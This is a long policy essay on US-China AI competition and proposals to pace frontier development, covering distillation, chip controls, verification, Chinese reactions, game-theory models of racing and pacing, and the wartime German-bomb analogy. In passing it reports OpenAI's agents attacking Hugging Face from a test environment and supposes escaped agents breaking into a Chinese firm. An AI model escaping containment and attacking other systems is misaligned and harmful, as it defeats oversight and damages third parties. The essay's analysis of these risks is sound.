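ChinaTalk disputes the assumption that Chinese developers would carry on as before if American developers slowed down. It compares the Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. They can train on American models' answers, copy methods that have already worked, and buy older training data for a fraction of its original price. An American slowdown would deprive them of some of this help.

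To measure the effect, the article starts with an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even after counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The past relationship between compute and model improvement suggests that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models. ChinaTalk concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any help from American progress.

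These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shorten the American lead. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, each accounts for a little over three months of the lead. If American developers gave up half of their compute, the 13 months would shrink to just under 10. If distillation still let Chinese developers recover 6.5 months, the American lead would be about three months. A second halving would eliminate it. ChinaTalk similarly expects limits on American developers' inputs to shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it.

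The article also considers letting companies build at full speed but hold each finished model back for an extra six months of tests. Chinese developers would then be learning from American models that were six months older, so the real gap might stay the same or widen. But the delay would do little about Amodei's main worries. AI would still speed up research inside the companies, and models could still do harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment long before any customer could have used them.

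All this depends on how much distillation helps, and the institute had little evidence for estimating that. The benefit may also be changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning protects its mathematical answers better than its programming, because users can still see the code it writes and run it to check that it works. In September, Alibaba's campaign to collect answers from Anthropic's models ran to 151 million exchanges and focused on software engineering and long tasks.

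If the defences hold, China should fall further behind, which would give the Americans more time for a slowdown. But that slowdown would have less effect on China, because Chinese developers would already have lost most of the help. A Chinese developer that could automate its own research, as Alibaba says Qwen has begun to do, would also need less of that help. ChinaTalk's argument is therefore strong against the fear that China would quickly overtake a slower United States, but weaker when applied to a slowdown lasting years.

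### What chip controls add

If the United States' lead limits how long it can slow down, a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. Asking the country to slow down and widen its lead is then consistent, though The New Indian Express finds a contradiction in it. On the same rough scale as before, doubling China's compute would shorten the American lead by just over three months, as much as halving American compute would. An official who approves large sales of Nvidia chips to China is therefore giving up time that could have gone to safety work.

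Anthropic similarly argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The US government has not followed this advice consistently. It still licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, and Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot in July of getting chips that were banned outright. The controls have kept the gap in compute wide, but Chinese models have still stayed within a few months of American ones.

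Chip controls also make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not sign a pacing agreement that keeps it in second place permanently. Salib proposes that the United States use the threat of "throttling" China to get a mutual deal. That threat might work if Chinese leaders believed that signing would end the restrictions, but they have less reason to believe this when Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while pursuing an agreement.

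### Whether anyone could verify a slowdown

The missile limits that Amodei cites worked partly because satellites could count missile silos. The New Indian Express also cites the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were much harder to detect. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs such as compute.

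This is the objection's strongest step, and the open letter's signatories accept it. They say the world lacks the tools for pacing and ask the US government to help build them. Embedded evaluators could tell the US government whether American companies were keeping to a limit. But the Chinese government would have little reason to trust reports from an American non-profit that works closely with those companies, and Amodei's plan includes no similar way to check Chinese developers.

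Some narrower promises would be easier to check. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test whether it will help with a biological weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite a test in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused such requests less reliably than American models. A model that passed could still become unsafe, because users can train the refusals away. Still, both governments could learn something about compliance from such tests without entering each other's data centres.

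### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Most people who make the objection take its third step for granted. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when armies also depend on factories, energy and allies. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant.

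Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, feared that no country would win an international race to the bottom. His argument is strongest if a developer that hurries is likely to lose control of its AI. If control turns out to be fairly easy, the lead matters more, and so does who has it. Amodei seems to hold a middle position, that control is possible but takes time. In that case, a lead is worth having mainly because the leader can use the extra time to work on safety.

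Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. Outside tests have mostly found weaker safeguards in Chinese models, so Amodei's worry has some basis. But his essay also credits American companies with "carefully preventing" these risks, even though it was prompted by an American company's agents attacking another firm.

### Reactions in China

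The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, interviewed several experts who saw the American argument as a dispute between two ways of holding China back. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reprinted the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). In it, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological dominance, and that companies talked of slowing down to stop competitors from catching up. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he added. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the companies' warnings about runaway AI a story that protected investors.

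Ma's suspicion is understandable, because Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. But Ma's prediction that no company would slow down was too strong. OpenAI had already paused some training in August and had just stopped training its most capable models again. Those pauses were short, though, and OpenAI made them in response to its own accidents, not to let anyone else catch up.

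Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had responded similarly to an essay that Amodei published in June. They examined the commercial and political interests behind Anthropic's policy proposals and the gap between its safety claims and those interests. American critics such as Karpf raise the same point about motives but do not claim that the aim is to contain China.

China's foreign ministry was milder. On 21 September its spokesman Guo Jiakun, asked about slowing down, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development together. In July Xi Jinping had told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and called for open-source AI and help for developing countries. These statements support joint rules in general but not slower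 development.

MacCarthy and Schonander report that Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, thought China was taking the risks of AI more seriously. A key technical advisory committee had published a realistic assessment of the weaknesses in Chinese models. This concern could support talks about testing and accidents, which would require less of Beijing than limiting how fast its companies catch up.

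Amodei's language may have made such talks harder. In a 2026 Straits Times article, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser wrote that China was unlikely to negotiate after being called "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The article also cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a shared threat. The study did not cover political leaders, who presumably care more about chips than about how they are described.

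### What the governments did

Trump rejected the proposal within three days. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. But on 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China-US AI Dialogue.

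Mint reports that the dialogue focuses on safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions. A week earlier, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had written in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but they had plenty to talk about. The agenda fits that description. The incident channel could be useful even if neither side slows down. If escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, Beijing would need a quick way to find out that nobody had ordered an attack.

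Four days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire outside auditors and each make a board committee responsible for oversight. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It brought other companies closer to the first step of Amodei's plan, but its main provisions do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

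Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the accord and the incident channel in November. He also asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and wanted to keep the export controls. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example means racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to race too.

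On 19 November Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, which Xi chaired, that the United States led the world in superintelligence. The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He also said superintelligence had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Less than two years after urging Trump to win the AI war, Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence.

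Bessent then described a further agreement, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed at their meeting in China to keep a human involved in every military decision that relies on AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. By contrast, Bill's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* recalls that President Biden and Xi publicly affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

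The agreement Bessent described would cover far more decisions than the 2024 agreement, but its requirements are much less clear. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is still involved in the decision, and no foreign government could tell whether he had thought about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. Even a detailed written version would govern only how armies use AI, not how fast OpenAI and Alibaba train new models.

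## Whether competitors can hold back together: two models from 2026

Some heads of AI companies have said they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange. In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they worked out when two firms would hold back out of self-interest, without an agreement.

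### A race against a rising safety threshold

Each of the two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Unlike competitors in the one-shot models of safety choice, the firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

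There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Only the leader's capability affects the hazard rate, so a firm that is behind cannot reduce the hazard by slowing down.

Before any disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

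exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and exp means the mathematical constant e raised to the power in brackets. Both α and β are positive, and α is larger. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that adds 0.1 to its capability raises its profit by about 22%, and the same gain by its rival lowers that profit by about 10%. If both advance together, each firm's profit grows at the rate α − β. Development costs nothing in the model, so the danger is the only reason to slow down.

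Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing firm always moves at speed 1. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level at the safety threshold advance with it at speed g. If they are below the threshold, they race up to it, and if they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them. If one firm has fallen behind, it races to draw level, and the leader chooses the best moment to stop and wait.

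### When pacing pays and why racing can persist

The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold. Suppose two firms are level and on the threshold, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, and discount future profits at a rate r of 3. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they face no danger. Each firm's future profits are then worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4

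times its current rate of profit. If both race, profits grow faster but may end at any time, so they are worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ)

Racing is worth the same as pacing together when the hazard rate λ is 0.5. In general, the two are equal when λ is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth both firms get by racing. Above that rate, both firms do better by pacing together. At λ = 0.9, for example, racing is worth 0.345 and pacing is still worth 0.4.

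These rates have no natural unit of time. If the firms discount profits at 10% a year, one unit of time in the model is 30 years, a hazard of 0.9 means 3% a year, and the tie comes at 1.7% a year. The firms count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be willing to pace at lower hazards.

Racing can be rational even when both firms would do better by pacing, because neither can bring about joint pacing alone. Suppose the rival will race whatever happens. If the two are level, a firm that slows down loses profit and removes none of the danger, since the rival sets the frontier. A firm that is ahead can remove the danger until the rival catches up. But the rival's capability keeps growing, so the leader gives up growth of (1 − g)α, which in the example is twice what it would give up under joint pacing. Racing therefore remains the best response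 to a racing rival unless the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

| Constant hazard rate | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

When the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same three regions apply to an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard rate that would give racing the same value.

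Suppose a leader is 0.1 ahead of its rival and exactly on the threshold, with a hazard of 0.9. If it races, its future profits are worth 0.345 times its current rate of profit. If it slows to the safe pace, they are worth 0.340 times that rate if both firms race once the rival has drawn level, and 0.370 times if both keep to the safe pace. Whether the leader gains by slowing down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

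A public promise to slow down could change that expectation, but the other firm would have little reason to believe it. Each firm gains when its rival slows down, so even a firm that intends to race would make the same promise.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the two cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.9 is far above both, so pacing is the only equilibrium. The firms then give up little by keeping to the threshold. This result is more encouraging than the earlier one from Stafford and his co-authors, in which competitors responded to safer technology by taking more risk, but it depends partly on how the hazard behaves. If the hazard starts at zero on the threshold and rises steadily above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability, because the danger from racing then grows only slowly.

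Whether firms pause also depends on where they start. At a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms will pause under the pacing strategy only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, which is just under two years of full-speed progress at a discount rate of 10% a year. If they are further above it, safety would take so long to catch up that they lose more by waiting than they gain, and both keep racing. Firms can therefore reject a proposal to pace that they would have accepted earlier.

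### Hidden progress

In the version described so far, each firm can always see the other's capability. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a version in which an AI model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when a firm deploys it, after a fixed lag L. Each firm starts at the safe pace and keeps to it unless it sees that the other has sped up, in which case it races from then on.

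A firm that secretly moves from speed g to speed 1 builds a lead of (1 − g)L, where L is the lag before its rival notices. The rival then races too but cannot close the gap, so the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. A longer lag makes this gain larger. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Between the two cutoffs, it survives only up to a certain lag, and above the upper cutoff it survives any lag.

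The maximum lag depends heavily on the hazard. With the numbers used above, it is about 15 months when the hazard is 0.55, just above the lower cutoff, and about 18 years when the hazard is 0.9. A few months of secrecy would then matter only if the case for pacing were already weak. But with these numbers, racing together raises profits by only about 3% a year, which is very slow for the AI industry. If growth, danger and discounting all ran ten times as fast, the maximum lags would be about six weeks and 1.8 years.

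The assumption that hidden models are harmless is also too generous, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

In this model, a firm can gain by committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest it could do this through embedded evaluators such as METR, which would shorten the time between a secret acceleration and its discovery. A firm that expects quick discovery has less to gain by cheating, and its rival has less reason to cheat first. Openness looked less favourable in the one-shot models because a developer that learned its rival was close could respond only by cutting its own precautions. Here the rival also learns whether the firm is keeping to the slower pace, and can choose to hold back only if it is.

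When firms are holding back together, one that falsely claims an internal breakthrough will seem to have stopped holding back, and a rival that believes the claim will start racing. An unverified claim of restraint gives the rival little reassurance, since a firm racing in secret would say the same thing. Evaluators can help with both problems only if the rival trusts them.

More transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops, because neither expects the other to respond in time. If news travels quickly, both eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped.

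Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, either outcome is possible, and faster detection can at first make matters worse. A firm loses less by waiting for proof, so one that would have stopped immediately now waits to see what its rival does. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still. Evaluators who report after several months could conceivably encourage less restraint than evaluators who report within days, or even than having no evaluators at all.

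### What three developers would do under a common rule

Fudenberg and Koh's model identifies when firms can hold back but doesn't estimate how much a real race would slow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the slowdown for three developers in one country. The developers must go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

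Each of the three developers decides what share of its compute to use for making its models more capable. 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. Compute doubles every six months. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a developer that moves more slowly knows more about safety by the time it reaches each dangerous level. A disaster at any developer destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one of them wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a developer's chances of winning it.

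When they race, the developers spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they would spend 0.06% and take 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. Gan then adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until racing developers chose to spend half their compute on research. The model's result is how much more slowly the same developers would choose to go under the common rule.

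The gap comes from what each side demands in return for another month of delay. A common rule accepts the delay if it lowers the total hazard by at least r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A racing developer demands a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. Each developer counts only one third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which raises the saving required to justify a month of delay from 0.25% to 0.75%. With κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points. Racing developers therefore reject any month of delay that saves less than about 8.3%, or 33 times what the common rule requires. The prize has this effect even though it rewards speed only moderately, since a developer that finishes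 a year before two equal rivals wins it 55% of the time instead of a third.

The formula also shows why extra competitors speed up the race. Two developers would take almost 28 months, while four or five would take less than 15.

The chance of disaster in the main scenario is 75% when developers race and about 6% under the common rule. The 75% is another input from the AI Futures Project and is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. Gan also ran the model at 25%, based on a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100:

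| | 75% scenario | 25% scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of disaster under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Compute spent on capability research under the common rule | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Length of the takeoff period under the common rule | 69 months | About 48 months |
| Hazard reduction that a racing developer demands, compared with the common rule | 33 times | 6.9 times |

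(The 48-month figure comes from putting 0.72% into Gan's formula for arrival dates.) A common rule still slows the developers greatly in the milder scenario, but it lowers the risk by only 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the 75% scenario. The prize also explains less of the gap in risk in the milder scenario. Removing the prize's reward for speed first closes 91% of the gap in the 75% scenario and 69% in the milder one. Removing it after making each developer count all the hazard it adds closes only 39% and 20%, respectively.

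Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10% for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Those estimates do not assume a race at full speed, so they are not directly comparable to the risk in the model. But if that risk is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed race, because developers would already spend more than half their compute on research without any prize. Gan's figures for the effect of competition are therefore not reliable for someone who thinks the danger is that small.

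Few governments would consider a rule that left 0.06% of compute for capability research. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the best share to leave is 7.7%. The period then lasts 30 months, and the chance of disaster in the main scenario falls from 75% to 47%.

### One developer's restraint, open publication and audits

If one of the three developers alone adopts the common rule's limit of 0.06% of compute, its rivals slow down from 50% of their compute to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound all three. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it withdrew its pledge to pause. In the model, though, the rivals do not speed up to exploit the gap, and a drop of 18 percentage points is a large benefit from one company's decision. Gan expects a voluntary pledge to fail because the developer that slows down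 bears the commercial cost.

If every developer immediately published all its findings on capability, none could get ahead, so racing would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would take into account all the danger its work added. They would then choose to slow down to the pace of the common rule.

Releasing an open-weight model falls well short of this, because the developer has already had a head start and often keeps the training data and code. Any research it keeps private restores part of the incentive to race. The theoretical model also includes loss of control as the only danger, so it leaves out what criminals might do with the published findings and how foreign competitors could use them to catch up.

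Gan's model gives less support to audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House Accord. If every developer had to devote 25% of its compute to safety research, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%, but developers would respond by raising the share they devote to capability from 50% to 75%. With the same safety requirement and a common speed limit, the chance would be 4%. Developers would also speed up if safety research became more productive. If researchers learned 25% faster, the risk would drop to 63% at an unchanged speed, but the faster development would bring it back up to 66%.

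The first of these responses is probably exaggerated. A developer that spent 25% of its compute on safety and 75% on capability would have none left for its customers, and the model leaves out the revenue it would lose. The conclusion that audits do not slow the race also follows almost directly from the assumption that an audit does not change what a developer gains by finishing early. An auditor who could block a release until the developer fixed a problem would impose a speed limit, at least on the AI model being released.

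### When the players are states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A government should be more willing to pace than a firm because it would count deaths and destruction as well as lost profits. But it may also care more about its position relative to its rival, which in their formula means a β closer to α. If β were 1.9 instead of 1 in the example, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper one would stay at 1. Bitter rivals gain little by racing together, so they would be better off pacing at almost any hazard. This widens the range of hazards at which racing is an equilibrium even though both would be better off pacing.

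The model also assumes that both sides know the hazard and agree on it. A government that thinks the hazard is below the lower cutoff sees no gain in joint pacing, however well inspectors can verify it. Scott Bessent's view that the biggest risk of AI is China getting ahead suggests he may consider the hazard that low.

A foreign rival also undermines the common rule for three domestic developers. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country with a follower six months behind. With research at 0.06%, the follower would overtake the leader in less than 14 months. Other domestic rules can increase the worldwide danger even while the leader stays ahead. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk raises the chance of a disaster somewhere in the world from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mainly towards the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time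 to develop equally dangerous ones.

An early pause works better. Gan assumes, using another input from the AI Futures Project, that the follower needs 12 months to overtake a leader that has stopped. If a country could delay only by the length of its lead, it would have six. The follower takes longer because it relies on the leader's work, and this help fades as it catches up. Gan used the 12-month figure to calculate that the leader's work accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader uses the 12 months for safety research, the chance of disaster in the model falls from 80% to 29%.

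The chance falls to 7% if both countries pause for 24 months and keep up their safety research. But this assumes that the danger ends everywhere once the first country gets through the takeoff period. If the second country still has to get through its own, the chance is 79% with the pause, compared with 99% when they race.

### How long an agreement could last

Each country would be tempted to cheat on a mutual pause. Gan uses invented payoffs of 2.5 for each country if both pause, 1.0 for each if both race, and, if only one advances, 3.2 for that country and 0.6 for the one that waits. If inspectors discover a secret programme in time, the other country restarts its own and the cheating country gets only 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. Deterring a government can therefore be much easier than stopping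 it, because about two thirds of secret attempts would still succeed at that level of inspection.

The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a secret programme. Both countries have stopped training better models, but their compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later needs less time to reach the frontier. The follower would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 if it started after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspections therefore have to become more intensive and expensive. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it cannot begin. The agreement can last until month 25.5 if inspectors also verify that the follower does as much safety research as the leader.

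The payoffs in that example imply milder risks than Gan's 75% scenario. With that scenario's risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, a race would be so dangerous that a country that discovered cheating would rather stay paused. Its threat to restart becomes credible only once safety research has made a race safer. In the 25% scenario, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement isn't worth the cost of inspections after month 0.1. Halving that cost extends the limit to month 5.3.

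Several of these assumptions fit the United States and China poorly. In the main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to having 1.7% of the leader's compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has sixteen times as much compute as China, which would put China at about 6%. That is close to another of Gan's cases, in which the agreement lasts only until month 8. Chinese developers use much of their compute to serve customers, so their research capacity may be smaller than this suggests, but a government running a secret programme could redirect that compute to research.

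Compute might not keep doubling every six months either. American export controls restrict China's supply of chips, and an agreement could limit new data centres in both countries. A pause that capped compute as well as training would give inspectors more time than Gan's pause would, but the two governments would have to count each other's chips.

Gan also treats the follower overtaking the leader during the pause as a decisive loss. That makes sense if a temporary lead would let China disable American data centres or win a war. If what matters is who finishes first, the danger in the simulation is smaller. Even when the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and nobody responds, the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

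Inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm, and both governments believe what they find. Real inspectors might mistake a large commercial workload for a secret training run, and each government might suspect them of working for the other. The model also gives each country a single decision-maker, although both have several competing developers. If inspectors found a secret training run at a Chinese company, Washington would have to judge whether Beijing had ordered it. A real government could ask Beijing to shut the run down, but a government in Gan's game can only restart the race or keep waiting.

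## The German atomic bomb and the missile gap: two overestimated rivals

In models of pacing, each competitor at least knows that it has a rival in the race, but the United States has twice sped up a weapons programme because it overestimated what a rival was doing. During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared a German atomic bomb, although Germany never announced a bomb project or began to build a bomb. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of mass-producing missiles that could reach America, but by 1961 it had only about four ready to fire.

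### What the scientists feared

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in the winter of 1938–39. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in America, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for years. He now feared a German bomb and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. As evidence, Einstein (1939) wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized and that an institute in Berlin was repeating American experiments. Both facts were consistent with a bomb project, but also with ordinary research on nuclear power.

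In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, figured out how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 would work. They wrote in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that it was "quite possible that nobody in Germany has yet realized" this. They still wanted production to start as soon as possible, because Germany might build a bomb and they saw no effective reply except the threat of using another.

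The MAUD committee, a group of British scientists that studied the idea for the government, was more confident that a bomb would work. Its *MAUD Committee Report* (1941) estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water, which is useful in nuclear reactors, but doubted that it would help anyone make a bomb soon. It worried more that its own methods were "likely to suggest themselves to any capable physicist". It also gave a reason for the work that did not depend on Germany, arguing that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended first because no country would want to be without such a weapon.

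The British findings encouraged Americans who wanted a larger programme and reminded them of Germany's head start, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941. The following June Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton was asking for his own programme to go faster, and he had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and that their government had made the same choices.

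### What Germany decided

The German army had run a uranium project since September 1939. On 5 December 1941 Erich Schumann, an army physicist, told the institutes involved that they could justify the work only if they were certain it would have a practical use in the foreseeable future. Eleven days later the army decided to cut its funding heavily and hand the project to a civilian research council, as Reed (2020) recounts in *Piles of piles*. The invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled and the army wanted weapons it could use in the current war, so it lost interest in an atomic bomb within weeks of Roosevelt's decision to pursue one.

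The physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed the project with the armaments minister, Albert Speer, in June 1942. Heisenberg later recalled that the government let reactor research continue on a modest scale and that "No orders were given to build atomic bombs" (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). The physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) adds that Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere, but the delay and the shortage of materials were reason enough to refuse a bomb project.

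German scientists also used the rival's supposed progress to defend their work. When the army withdrew from the project, they risked losing their exemption from military service. They stressed how powerful atomic bombs would be and warned that the Americans were apparently working on them. Speer then agreed to support their research, according to *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) by the historian Mark Walker. Their warning was correct, but it led only to a research budget. Germany spent about 10 million marks on wartime nuclear research and 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

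Historians disagree about how close Germany came to building an atomic bomb. In an article for the Deutsches Museum, Walker calls the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. In his view, German scientists did as much as they could with the resources they had. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that nobody in Germany properly worked out how a bomb would function. But they think a determined project started by mid-1940 might have produced a few plutonium bombs, though the odds were poor. On either account, it was reasonable to worry in 1940 and 1941, because Germany had capable physicists and nobody outside could know what its government would decide.

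### How the Allies learned there was no German bomb

German journals published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many of them by the physicists a bomb project would have needed most. Peierls studied them for the British and found no sign of a crash programme. As Popp and colleagues report, Soviet scientists drew a similar conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg had found time to publish. By the end of 1943 British intelligence thought the German project was making no real progress.

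In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely but would not treat the question as closed, because the Allies had not explained away reports that Germany had enough raw material. Two months later Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, read a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that they might be feigning ignorance. An analyst who suspects deception can dismiss almost any reassuring publication in this way.

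American and British physicists stopped publishing on fission to hide their work from Germany. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the lack of papers, inferred that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

The Allies got better evidence about Germany from Alsos, a mission that followed the advancing armies to seize nuclear materials and question scientists. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured documents that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves waited for full confirmation, which came in spring 1945, when the Allies captured the remaining laboratories and scientists.

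### Why the Americans finished the bomb

On 23 April 1945 Groves told the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) gives reasons to continue that had nothing to do with Germany: the bomb should help win the war sooner and save American lives, and the United States had to keep its lead in atomic energy afterwards. It also claims that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". That claim would have surprised many of his scientists. IEER's *always the target* reports that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, said they had never imagined using the bomb against Japan.

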